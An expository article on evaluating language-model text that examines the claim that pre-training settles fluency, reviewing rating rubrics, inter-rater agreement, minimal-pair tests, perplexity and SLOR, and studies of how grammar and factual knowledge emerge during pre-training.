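# Fluency from pre-training, and the evaluation of factuality and coherence in language-model output

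## The claim that pre-training settles fluency, and the experiment behind it

In the evaluation of machine-written text, fluency is how grammatical and easy to read a text is, regardless of its content. Language models, the word-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do well on fluency but less well on factuality, which is whether a text's statements are true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, lists fluent conversation in many languages among the things general-purpose AI can do, and writing without false statements at very high reliability among the things it cannot.

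Older text-generation programs assembled sentences from hand-written rules and templates. In their encyclopedia article *Natural Language Generation*, van Miltenburg and Lin (2025) note that these programs usually got their facts right but their text did not always read well. Neural systems, which learn from examples, tend to produce fluent text but sometimes get the facts wrong.

If every system is fluent, researchers learn little from asking people to rate fluency. *Multi-Task Pre-Training for Plug-and-Play Task-Oriented Dialogue System* (Su, Shu and colleagues, 2021) drew this conclusion from a small human evaluation of two dialogue systems. It credited the systems' fluency to pre-training and recommended that research turn to other qualities. The evaluation supports some steps in this reasoning much better than others.

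### Pre-training and later training

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model predicts words in a very large body of general text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) whenever a prediction is wrong. Developers call the result a base model. Later training may be fine-tuning, in which the model trains further on examples of one task or of instructions with good answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the procedure rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

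Van Miltenburg and Lin credit pre-training with giving models both general linguistic knowledge and knowledge of the world. So anyone who holds that pre-training settles fluency but not factuality has to explain why it would teach language so much better than facts.

Su and colleagues compared two systems built on different base models. Their own system, PPTOD, started from T5. *mT5* (2020), the paper on T5's multilingual successor, explains that T5's developers took about 750 gigabytes of English web text, hid runs of consecutive words or word pieces, and trained the model to restore them. The rival system, SOLOIST, started from the smallest public version of GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters that predicts each word from the words before it. The version of PPTOD in the human evaluation had about 220 million parameters, and both models are tiny by the standards of 2026.

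Both systems were then trained further on conversations. *SOLOIST* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020) used two collections of dialogues in which people had labelled what the user wanted at each point. Su and colleagues combined eleven collections, with more than 2.3 million utterances, and could include partly labelled data. Both groups also call this stage pre-training, although it follows the general pre-training of T5 and GPT-2. Su and colleagues credit the general stage with fluency.

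### What a task-oriented dialogue system does

A task-oriented dialogue system helps a user do something specific, such as book a table, rather than just chat. Peng and colleagues describe the traditional design as four modules in sequence. The first identifies what the user intends. The second keeps the "belief state", a running record of the user's requirements, which the system uses to query a database. The third picks the next action, such as asking a question or making an offer, and the last turns that action into a sentence.

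In an example from Su and colleagues, a user asks for an expensive Indian restaurant. The system records the cuisine and price range, finds 14 matches and asks which part of town the user prefers. Later the user tries to book a hotel room for two nights, the booking fails, and the user asks for one night instead. The system has to change the length of stay in its record from two to one and keep everything else the same.

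PPTOD and SOLOIST each do all of this with a single model. SOLOIST produces the record and then the reply in one continuous sequence. PPTOD receives a separate written instruction for each job, a design Su and colleagues chose partly because mistakes accumulate in a long chain. PPTOD still needs the record first because the database query depends on it.

Both models write replies with placeholders for most of the names and numbers, such as the restaurant, the cuisine or the telephone number, and ordinary software fills them in afterwards. If the record has the wrong area in it, a well-formed reply can still name the wrong hotel. The wording and many of the facts in these systems come from different places, so it would not be surprising if the wording were nearly perfect and the facts were less accurate.

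The test conversations came from *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), a collection of typed conversations between crowd workers. One worker played a tourist with a set of instructions, and the other played a clerk with access to a database covering seven domains, including hotels, trains and restaurants. Some instructions were impossible to satisfy at first, so the tourist had to change the request midway. The collection holds 10,438 dialogues, 1,000 of which were set aside for testing. Researchers compare a system's reply with the "reference", which is what the human clerk wrote at that point in the conversation.

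### How people score text

People usually evaluate text by hand by having several raters score it on a short ordered scale, called a Likert scale after the psychologist Rensis Likert. His original had five answers, from "strongly disapprove" to "strongly approve", and five points are common. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used Likert scales, more than used any other method. The survey also relays long-standing objections that raters find these scales unintuitive and often disagree, and that most of the usual statistics are doubtful because the scores give an order but not the distance between steps.

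Su and colleagues used three points, 0, 1 and 2. Their guidelines, slightly shortened, define them as follows.

| Quality | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The system completely understands the user's goal and intent | It partially understands them | It does not understand them at all |
| Truthfulness | The reference reply supports all the facts in the response, or allows the reader to infer them | The reference reply partially supports the facts | The response contradicts facts in the reference reply |
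| Coherency | The response is logically coherent with the dialogue context | It contains minor information that is off the topic | It is completely irrelevant to the context |
| Fluency | The response is grammatically correct and easy to understand | It contains minor errors that do not affect understanding | It does not make sense and is unreadable |

Under the guidelines, graders judge truthfulness by comparing the response with what the human clerk wrote, not with the database or the world. Researchers usually call support from a given source faithfulness, which can differ from factuality. In the printed example, PPTOD reports two three-star hotels in the centre, whereas the clerk simply offered one of them by name. The count may well be correct, but the clerk's reply does not support it. When the booking finally succeeds, PPTOD and the clerk give different confirmation codes, and a grader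 has to decide whether that is a contradiction.

The coherency scale also has a gap, because its lower two levels concern only relevance. A reply that stays on topic but contradicts something the system said two turns earlier should not get a 2, but it doesn't fit the description of either lower level.

### The evaluation and its results

Su and colleagues drew 50 dialogue sessions at random from the MultiWOZ test set. Five graders proficient in English scored the replies of PPTOD, those of SOLOIST and the human reference, except that the reference received a 2 for truthfulness by definition because it was the standard of comparison.

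| | Understanding | Truthfulness | Coherency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPTOD | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.83 | 1.99 |
| SOLOIST | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.64 | 1.97 |
| Human reference | 1.92 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.641 | 0.598 | 0.668 | 0.806 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how much graders agree beyond what chance would produce. If P is the observed share of agreeing pairs of graders and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, then kappa is (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ). A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Su and colleagues call their values strong, but the graders agreed least about truthfulness, one of the qualities evaluators should turn to if the argument is right.

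The researchers compared the systems with the sign test, which counts how often each system has the higher score in a pair and ignores ties and the size of the differences. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed if each system were equally likely to score higher. PPTOD beat SOLOIST on truthfulness and coherency with p below 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance. Su and colleagues report no significant difference for understanding, where the gap was only 0.08.

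For fluency, they instead compared each system with the human reference and found p above 0.4, which means the test detected no difference between the machines' replies and the clerk's. The p-value does not compare PPTOD with SOLOIST, though their averages are only 0.02 apart. PPTOD's average is slightly above the human one.

An average of 1.99 corresponds to about one score of 1 for every ninety-nine scores of 2. That is generous if the printed example is typical, because it contains "a indian restaurant" and "2 3-star hotel", the kind of error that appears when software inserts a value into a fixed template. Under a strict reading of the guidelines, such a reply scores 1. The graders may have seen few such errors in their 50 sessions, or they may have overlooked errors that did not slow their reading. If they overlooked them, the fluency scores measure readability more than grammar.

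Su and colleagues concluded from these results that fluency is "largely guaranteed by the prior syntactic knowledge from pre-trained language models", and that future research should focus more on other aspects of dialogue systems.

### The argument in premises

Laid out in full, the reasoning needs four premises:

1. The fluency of these systems comes from pre-training.
2. Pre-trained systems therefore score alike on fluency.
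3. The same systems still differ in factuality and in coherence with the context.
4. Judges can rate factuality and coherence without letting fluent wording sway them.

Su and colleagues state or imply three of the premises behind the conclusion that evaluation should shift from fluency to factuality and coherence. The conclusion also depends on a fourth, unstated premise, that fluency doesn't affect how people judge truth. If smooth prose raises the scores people give for truth, those scores will still partly reflect fluency after evaluators stop rating it separately.

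The experiment best supports premise 3, that the systems still differ in other respects. They differed by 0.22 on truthfulness and 0.19 on coherency, around ten times the gap on fluency. Automatic scores on the full test set also support the premise. One, Inform, is the percentage of dialogues in which the system offers something that fits the request. Another, Success, also requires the system to supply every detail the user asked for. PPTOD scored 89.2 on Inform and 79.4 on Success, while SOLOIST scored 85.5 and 72.9. These scores measure task completion, which is not quite the same as truthfulness, but they don't depend on graders' impressions.

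The earlier evaluation by Peng and colleagues shows a similar pattern. In 120 sessions with SOLOIST, crowd workers completed their task about 92% of the time, compared with 68% for the winner of a previous competition. On a five-point scale for whether replies were appropriate and human-like, SOLOIST scored 4.43 and the winner 4.29. This is weaker evidence, since Peng and colleagues took the competitor's figures from an earlier evaluation and their scale mixes fluency with fit to the conversation. Weaker entrants also scored lower on the scale, as low as 3.56.

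None of this explains why PPTOD was more truthful than SOLOIST, because the two systems differed in base model, size, later training and method of producing replies. The cause does not matter for premise 3, which requires only that a difference exist. However, the evidence for that difference comes from two systems and one collection of English conversations, and the graders measured faithfulness to a clerk's reply.

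The three averages, which lie between 1.97 and 1.99, also directly support premise 2, that pre-trained systems score alike on fluency. However, a test that detects no difference so close to the top of a three-point scale does not show that the systems are equally fluent.

The ratings cannot establish Premise 1. Both systems had been through general pre-training, and without a comparison system that had not, we cannot tell where the fluency came from. Su and colleagues ran one experiment on training stages, using the smallest T5. Adding their dialogue stage raised Inform from 83.1 to 87.8 and Success from 72.4 to 75.3. But both versions kept T5's pre-training, and they report no fluency ratings for either. Their explanation is plausible, but it relies on background knowledge about language models that their own data do not supply.

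The experiment also did not test premise 4, the independence of the judges. The same five people scored all four qualities, and nobody varied the wording of a reply while holding its facts constant. The results are partly reassuring. The two systems were almost equally fluent, so fluency as the graders scored it can hardly account for PPTOD's lead in truthfulness. The graders could also check against the clerk's reply, which left them less room to rely on a general impression than if they had only been asked whether a text was true. But the design cannot rule out that good prose raised both systems' scores, so that 1.51 and 1.29 are both too high.

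Dialogue researchers have since moved in the direction that Su and colleagues recommended, though not necessarily because of them. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods of 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. They found that the use of fluency as a criterion declined sharply in dialogue research, which they attributed to better models. The use of informativeness also declined sharply, so the change was not limited to the quality that pre-training supposedly guarantees.

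Papers have also come to rely more on LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade another model's output. Across all the tasks in the survey, the share of papers using them rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share with a human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. In 2025, only 16% of papers checked their LLM judges against human ratings. Su and colleagues needed Premise 4 to hold for five human graders, but it now has to hold for language models too.

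## What fluency is and how it is measured

Fluency became a standard score in evaluating machine translation. In the early 1990s, the US defence research agency, ARPA, had English speakers score the output of translation programs for adequacy and fluency. To score adequacy, they compared the output with a professional translation and judged how much of the meaning it preserved. To score fluency, they judged only whether the output was good English, without seeing another version. A well-written mistranslation could therefore get full marks for fluency and low marks for adequacy.

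Text-generation researchers kept the term "fluency" but do not fully agree on its meaning. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, call a sentence fluent if a human reader perceives it as natural. They add that other researchers use the terms naturalness, grammaticality or readability, and that the definitions of all these terms vary slightly. Su and colleagues' guidelines combined grammaticality and readability.

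### Fluency and its neighbours

Grammaticality is whether a sentence follows the rules of the language. "The room the guest the clerk greeted booked is free" is grammatical, but few people can read it without stopping, so it is not fluent. Readability is how easy a text is to read. "Room free Friday, £60" takes almost no effort, although it is not a full sentence. Naturalness is whether a competent speaker would use that wording. "The room is in an unoccupied condition" is grammatical and clear, but odd. Style is the choice between equally well-formed wordings, such as "Sure, it's yours!" and "We are pleased to confirm your reservation."

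Linguists also speak of acceptability, which is how good a sentence seems to a speaker. Kann and colleagues point out that it can differ from grammaticality. Their example is Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but unacceptable. A rater who scores fluency by how a sentence sounds may well give such a sentence a lower score because it makes no sense.

Coherence with the context and factuality differ from fluency in a more basic way, because each relates the text to something outside it. In *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in*, Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen (2023) write fluency as a function of the reply alone, coherence as a function of the reply and the earlier turns, and factual consistency as a function of the reply and a known fact. In their example, someone asks when the film *Pulp Fiction* came out and is told that Uma Thurman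 is a very popular actress. The reply is fluent and true, but it does not answer the question. On this view, a judge should be able to score fluency without seeing the earlier turns or the known fact.

### Four replies to one request

Suppose a user asks for a hotel room for one night, on Friday. The database has one match, the Acorn, which has a room free that night for £60. The database also lists a museum that closes at five on Fridays. The table shows scores for four possible replies on the 0 to 2 scale that Su and colleagues used, except that factuality here means agreement with the database.

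| Reply | Fluency | Factuality | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Acorn has a room free on Friday night for £60. | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| I'm sorry, the Acorn has no rooms free on Friday night. | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The city museum closes at five on Fridays. | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Acorn have room free in Friday night, it cost £60. | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last reply is the only one that loses marks for fluency, and it would serve the user better than the second or third.

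PPTOD made a similar error when it produced "curry garden is a indian restaurant". The model wrote "a" before separate software filled in the cuisine, and "a" is correct before "Chinese" or "Thai" but not before "Indian". The error is therefore weak evidence of what the model learned about English in pre-training. Raters see only the finished sentence, so a fluency rating measures the model and the software together.

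### How rubrics disagree

Published instructions for judges define fluency differently. In *LingGen*, Elgaar and Amiri (2024) had people rate text from systems that control properties such as sentence length and vocabulary. They defined fluency as both grammatical correctness and logical flow, and capped the score at 3 out of 5 for text with perfect grammar but flawed logic. They also told judges to ignore factual correctness, so a judge who reads an implausible sentence has to decide whether the problem is its logic or its facts.

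Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave an LLM judge much narrower instructions. They told the judge to ignore whether a response was false, off-topic or too casual, and to lower the score only for problems that make reading harder. A response with a few small slips that a reader can easily read past should still get a 4 out of 5.

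| | Su and colleagues | Elgaar and Amiri | Anand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0 to 2 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Flawed logic | No rule | Score of 3 at most | Counts only if it disrupts reading |
| False statements | Separate score | Ignored | Ignored |
| Register | No rule | Phrasing should suit the context | Ignored |
| Likely score for "curry garden is a indian restaurant" | 1 | 3 | 4 |

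The scores in the last row are interpretations of the rubrics, not published ratings. The same sentence scores at the midpoint of the first two scales and three-quarters of the way up the third. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, instead had an LLM judge give a single fluency score for linguistic quality, coherence and readability combined.

Whether fluency is saturated therefore depends on how it is defined. A system that always writes grammatical, readable sentences might still contradict itself sometimes, as in "The Acorn is full on Friday, so I have booked you a room there for Friday." It could average close to 5 under Anand and colleagues' instructions, leaving little room to improve. Each self-contradictory reply would get at most 3 under Elgaar and Amiri's instructions, so a more logical system would score noticeably higher.

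Elgaar and Amiri had people rate four systems, and the average ratings ranged from 3.73 to 4.60, although all four systems started from the same small pre-trained model. The broad rubric may not explain this spread, because methods that force a model to hit numerical targets can damage its text. When one of the four systems was given a target of a single five-word sentence, it produced a web address.

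Su and colleagues' argument works best with a narrow definition of fluency. If fluency includes logic, the premise that pre-trained systems score alike on it is much harder to defend. The proposal to turn from fluency to coherence also no longer makes sense, because the fluency score already partly measures coherence.

### Ratings

Human ratings, such as those Su and colleagues collected, are the most direct measure of fluency, because fluency depends partly on how readers perceive the text.

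However, judges often disagree. Elgaar and Amiri had two people rate each text, and the kappa was 0.32. Kann and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.337 for ratings of shortened sentences on a scale from 1 to 3. Su and colleagues' graders reached 0.806 on fluency. The three groups used different versions of the statistic and different texts, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

Raters may also confuse wording with content. Kann and colleagues report extreme cases in which one rater gave a sentence the highest score for fluency and the lowest for content, and another did the reverse. Both raters apparently saw a fault but disagreed about which kind it was. An average score also doesn't show what went wrong, because a missing article and a clumsy phrase can both receive a 1.

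### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ in one detail. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) gives the example "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". BLiMP, the best-known English collection, has about 1,000 pairs for each of 67 types of contrast.

The test uses the probabilities that a language model computes anyway:

1. The model gives a probability for each word, given the words before it.
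2. The researcher multiplies these, or adds their logarithms, to get the probability of each whole sentence.
3. The model passes if the grammatical sentence is the more probable one.
4. The final score is the share of pairs passed, and guessing would give 50%.

Researchers use pairs because a sentence's probability alone does not reliably indicate whether it is grammatical. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain why in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, using a simple model of how sentences arise. A writer has a message m and expresses it either grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s is the sum, over all messages and both values of g, of P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m). The last factor, the probability of the message, does not depend on grammar and can outweigh the other two. For example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The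 moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

In a good minimal pair, the two sentences express nearly the same message, so the probability of the message, P(m), hardly affects the comparison. Hu and colleagues tested two English models on such pairs, and the models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time. They then pooled all the sentences and measured how often a random grammatical sentence scored above a random ungrammatical one. None of the scoring formulas they tried got above 75%, where 50% is chance.

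Critics such as Evelina Leivada argue that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a comparison sentence differs from people. Hu and colleagues reply that when sentences are unpaired, the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical ones should overlap in any model whose probabilities also reflect meaning. Their reply shows that the overlap does not prove that a model fails to capture grammar, but in practice there is still no probability threshold that will identify the ungrammatical sentences in a system's output.

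Rare words show the same effect. When White and Arase rebuilt BLiMP with rare vocabulary, sentence probabilities fell steeply in every base model they tested, but accuracy on minimal pairs fell by at most 2.6 percentage points.

Minimal-pair tests miss much of what raters mean by fluency. The sentences are short and stand alone, so the tests do not cover flow across a paragraph. They also compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences supplied by researchers, and do not examine the text a system produces. PPTOD's underlying model might well assign a higher probability to "an indian restaurant" than to "a indian restaurant", and the finished reply would still contain the error.

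### Perplexity and SLOR

Researchers can score a system's own output by its probability under a language model. The simplest such score is perplexity, exp(−ln p(S) / |S|), where p(S) is the probability the model assigns to the text and |S| is the text's length in words. Dividing by length keeps long texts from scoring badly just because they are long. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 79 means that the model's average uncertainty about each word equals that of a choice among 79 equally likely words.

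Perplexity has the faults of raw probability, since a rare word raises it even in a perfect sentence. Kann and colleagues illustrate this with a citizen of France and a citizen of Tuvalu: the sentences are equally fluent, but the second is less probable. They therefore use SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio:

SLOR(S) = (ln p_model(S) − ln p_unigram(S)) / |S|

A sentence's unigram probability is based only on how often each of its words occurs in general, regardless of context. Subtracting it removes the penalty for words that are rare in general. Higher scores indicate greater fluency. The table uses invented probabilities for three short sentences.

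| Sentence | p_model, word by word | p_unigram, word by word | Perplexity | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She visited France | 0.02 × 0.005 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.005 × 0.0001 × 0.0002 = 10⁻¹⁰ | 79 | 3.30 |
| She visited Tuvalu | 0.02 × 0.005 × 0.00002 = 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.005 × 0.0001 × 0.0000002 = 10⁻¹³ | 794 | 3.30 |
| She visit France | 0.02 × 0.00002 × 0.02 = 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.005 × 0.0001 × 0.0002 = 10⁻¹⁰ | 500 | 1.46 |

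For the first sentence, ln p_model is −13.12 and ln p_unigram is −23.03. The difference is 9.90, and dividing by three words gives 3.30. "Tuvalu" is a thousand times rarer than "France" both in context and in general, so the difference is unchanged and the second sentence gets the same SLOR. The ungrammatical sentence has a better perplexity than the one about Tuvalu but the lowest SLOR.

Hu and colleagues show that SLOR is the average amount by which the preceding words raise the log probability of the next one. Kann and colleagues tested SLOR and perplexity on 2,955 shortened sentences, using a type of neural network that predates today's models. SLOR correlated more strongly with human fluency ratings, at 0.454 compared with 0.325 for perplexity (in absolute value), where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A correlation of 0.454 is still too weak for SLOR to replace human judges for individual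 sentences.

Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) found in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* that SLOR overcorrects for length and word frequency, and that larger models need less adjustment for frequency. A formula that suits one model may therefore distort the scores of another.

A very predictable text can also get a better score than a well-written one. Elgaar and Amiri measured perplexity, where lower is better, with a version of GPT-2. The human-written reference texts scored 35.4 and the output of a system called BOLT scored 12.0. Human judges rated four systems for fluency, and BOLT got the lowest rating although it had the best perplexity of the four.

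Neither formula separates wording from content, because a surprising statement contains surprising words whether or not it reads well. If the researcher includes the user's request when computing the probability, the score reflects coherence as well as fluency, so the reply about the museum will probably score worse than it would alone.

### Formal and functional competence

The measures so far apply to texts or pairs of sentences, but cognitive scientists make a related distinction between two kinds of linguistic ability. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) defines formal linguistic competence as knowledge of a language's rules and statistical patterns, and functional linguistic competence as the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and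 understanding other people.

Mahowald and colleagues base the distinction between formal and functional competence on evidence from the human brain. One network of regions responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or follow a logical argument. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost almost all language through brain damage, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Mahowald and colleagues argue that learning to predict words is enough for a model to master formal competence but not necessarily functional competence, which they called patchy in the models of the time.

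Fluency is roughly what formal competence produces, while factuality and coherence with the context depend mostly on functional competence. In the hotel example, a system needs formal competence to write "The Acorn has a room free" and functional competence to get the availability right. The match is imperfect for meaning, because Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words, and how they combine, as formal, but general knowledge of concepts as functional. The dispute over whether flawed logic lowers a fluency score concerns the same boundary.

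The distinction between formal and functional language abilities may not describe how language models work inside. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested this in five models, using five formal and five functional tasks. For each task they searched for a circuit, a small part of the network that can perform the task when the rest is disabled. If models separated the two kinds of ability as the brain does, the circuits for formal tasks would overlap heavily with one another and little with those for functional tasks.

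Formal and functional circuits did overlap little, but the formal circuits also overlapped little with one another, so the researchers found no single "language network". A second test partly supported the distinction, because circuits for formal tasks performed other formal tasks better than functional ones, and the reverse also held. Hanna and colleagues add that some neuroscientists doubt the separation even in the human brain.

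The objection weakens the analogy with the brain more than it weakens the evaluation of text. Evaluators can score fluency and factuality separately as long as some texts are high in one and low in the other, and such texts exist however a model produces them. Studying circuits in finished models cannot show whether pre-training teaches the two abilities to different degrees.

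## Why grammar is learned early in pre-training and facts are not

Su and colleagues credited pre-training with the fluency of PPTOD and SOLOIST, but they did not compare them with a system that had no pre-training. Two kinds of study test the claim more directly. In one, people rate pre-trained systems alongside systems that learned only from the task data. In the other, researchers pre-train models of different sizes, or on different amounts of text, and test what each can do.

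### Systems without pre-training

*Promoting Open-domain Dialogue Generation through Learning Pattern Information between Contexts and Responses* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared chat systems built on GPT-2, the model that SOLOIST started from, with systems built on LSTMs, an older type of neural network. The LSTM systems had no general pre-training and learned only from the dialogues in the experiment, which were about 131,000 utterance-reply pairs in the Persona-Chat dataset and 76,000 in the DailyDialog dataset. Five reviewers scored replies to 100 test samples on a scale from 0 to 2, without knowing which system had written them. The table gives the scores for the basic version of each system.

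| | Fluency, Persona-Chat | Coherence, Persona-Chat | Fluency, DailyDialog | Coherence, DailyDialog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no pre-training | 1.823 | 0.825 | 1.946 | 0.771 |
| GPT-2, pre-trained | 1.865 | 1.172 | 1.933 | 1.293 |

The fluency scores are almost equal, and on DailyDialog the system without pre-training scored slightly higher. A system evidently doesn't need pre-training to get a high fluency rating for short chat replies. Pre-training seems to have made much more difference to coherence. This is a problem for Su and colleagues, who wanted researchers to study coherence, among other qualities, instead.

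The LSTM system may have scored well on fluency because it gave safe replies. Liu and colleagues note that dialogue models tend to fall back on replies such as "I don't know", which are grammatical but useless. They also measured variety by counting the different two-word sequences in a system's output, relative to the output's length. On Persona-Chat the LSTM system scored 0.017 and the GPT-2 system 0.092. A system that repeats a few stock sentences has few chances to make a grammatical mistake, so its fluency score does not show whether it could write a wider range of sentences grammatically.

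The systems also differ in architecture and size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training. A better control would be a model with GPT-2's architecture, trained from scratch on the same dialogues.

An earlier study of summaries suggests the opposite. In *Low-Resource Dialogue Summarization with Domain-Agnostic Multi-Source Pretraining* (2021), three volunteers compared pairs of summaries of 100 chat conversations and picked the more fluent one. The summaries came from six sources, including the human-written reference. The two pre-trained systems did significantly better than the other systems and were not significantly different from each other. This pattern is what we would expect from premises 1 and 2 together. The benefit is probably clearer in summaries because stock sentences are of little use there. The volunteers also had to choose between two texts, whereas reviewers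 using a scale from 0 to 2 can give both texts full marks.

### How much text grammar takes

Learning curves are better evidence about pre-training because researchers vary the pre-training itself. The classic study, *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020), tested versions of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. These were pre-trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and the standard version on about 30 billion.

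In one test, called probing, the researchers froze each model and trained a small classifier to recover grammatical features, such as parts of speech, from the model's internal representations. About 10 million words of pre-training were enough for 90% of the improvement in syntax. A pronoun task that requires common sense improved significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

They also tested the models on BLiMP, the collection of English minimal pairs. Models trained on 100 million words came within 9 percentage points of human accuracy, and training on 300 times as much text raised accuracy by only 6 more points. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. On most of these tasks, scores rose fastest after the first billion words and were still rising at 30 billion.

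The 90% figure is relative to the best model in the study, so it doesn't mean that a model with 10 million words of pre-training has learned 90% of English syntax. A classifier may also find a feature that the model hardly uses. The commonsense result comes from a single noisy task that does not test facts such as dates or places.

The amount of distinct text may also matter less than it appears to from the curves. Zhang and colleagues point out that T5's developers got similar results on such tasks with about 500 million words, repeated many times, and with 34 billion. They suggest that, within limits, the length of training may matter more than how much of the text is distinct.

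A recent French model gives a similar result for grammar. In *Right Tool, Right Job*, Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026) pre-trained a model of 125 million parameters on 92 million words of French, less than a thousandth of what large models get. It chose the grammatical sentence in 86% of 1,761 minimal pairs written for Quebec French. The model went through the text five times. Its accuracy on the pairs changed by only about 0.4 percentage points between passes while its word predictions kept improving, so little of what it was still learning was grammar of the kind tested.

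The same model scored at chance on a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world. When Wasserman and Beauchemin replaced 38 million words of the training text with Wikipedia articles chosen to suit that test, accuracy rose by less than one point. These results are weak evidence of a contrast between grammar and knowledge. Wasserman and Beauchemin expect a French model to score near chance on English tests whatever facts it has learned, so the results bear on knowledge only if this test was in French.

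### Grammar and facts in the same models

In *Neurograf v1*, Rotaru (2026) compared the two abilities more directly by training five Romanian models with 160 million to 6 billion parameters. All five trained on the same 131 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order, and Rotaru tested them before any further training.

The grammar test had 100 items, each with an opening and two continuations, one grammatical and one not. Rotaru reports the margin, which is the average log probability per token of the grammatical continuation minus that of the ungrammatical one. A margin of zero means no preference. The test of facts used 1,000 four-choice questions from the Romanian edition of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, so guessing gets about 25% right. The choice with the highest average log probability counts as the model's answer.

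| Parameters | Grammar margin | Share of largest model's margin | Quiz accuracy | Share of largest model's lead over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 1.47 | 83% | 35.9% | 27% |
| 560 million | 1.61 | 91% | 42.2% | 43% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.71 | 96% | 51.6% | 67% |
| 3.2 billion | 1.77 | over 99% | 61.4% | 91% |
| 6 billion | 1.78 | 100% | 65.0% | 100% |

The raw columns cannot be compared directly because grammar is measured as a margin in log probability and the quiz as a percentage of correct answers. The two columns of shares, calculated here from Rotaru's figures, put both on a scale from no ability (0%) to the largest model's ability (100%). On this scale, the smallest model reached 83% for grammar but only 27% for the quiz.

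The comparison depends on how we measure progress. If we measure it as a share of the total gain between the smallest and the largest model, the last step, from 3.2 to 6 billion parameters, accounts for 2.5% of the gain in grammar and 12% of the gain on the quiz. Progress on the quiz was also slowing, but less sharply.

There are also other reasons to be cautious about Rotaru's results. One hundred simple items cannot represent Romanian grammar, and an average margin doesn't show how many items a model got right. Rotaru trained each size only once, so the tiny difference between the two largest models could be due to chance.

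Pre-training on more text does not always add facts. Compared with the largest model, which had 22 tokens of text per parameter, the smallest had about 800. The smallest model's quiz accuracy reached 34–38% fairly early and stayed there. At that size, factual knowledge had levelled off too, at a low level, and raising it took more parameters.

### Does coherence also come late?

Su and colleagues wanted researchers to turn to coherence as well as factuality, so it matters whether coherence also develops more slowly than grammar. Researchers often cite *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) for the view that it does. Eldan and Li trained very small models on synthetic stories that use only words a child of three or four would know. GPT-4 then graded the models' completions of about 50 story openings, giving marks out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. Eldan and Li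 concluded that small models can master grammar, but that consistency emerges only in larger ones.

Their table of results supports this less than one would expect. It gives each score both raw and normalised so that the worst model in the table scores 0 and GPT-4 scores 1. In the rows selected here, width is the number of values the model uses to represent each token, and layers are the successive stages of processing.

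| Model | Grammar, raw | Consistency, raw | Grammar, normalised | Consistency, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64, 12 layers | 6.19 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Width 128, 2 layers | 6.43 | 4.75 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Width 128, 12 layers | 7.25 | 7.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Width 256, 12 layers | 7.80 | 8.38 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Width 768, 8 layers | 8.62 | 9.34 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 large, 774 million parameters | 6.43 | 6.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

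Grammar's largest normalised lead is 0.17, in the two-layer model with a width of 128. The lead is below 0.1 for most models and disappears for some. Normalising may hide part of a real lead, because even the worst model got 4.33 for grammar but only 2.41 for consistency. But nobody knows whether GPT-4 was equally strict about the two qualities. Eldan and Li also report that grammar scores levelled off earlier during training, which is better support for their view.

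The stories contain few of the names, dates and places that fill an encyclopedia. Models with under 10 million parameters trained on them could write several grammatical and fairly consistent paragraphs. Eldan and Li suggest that small models trained on ordinary web text may struggle because they have to store so much else.

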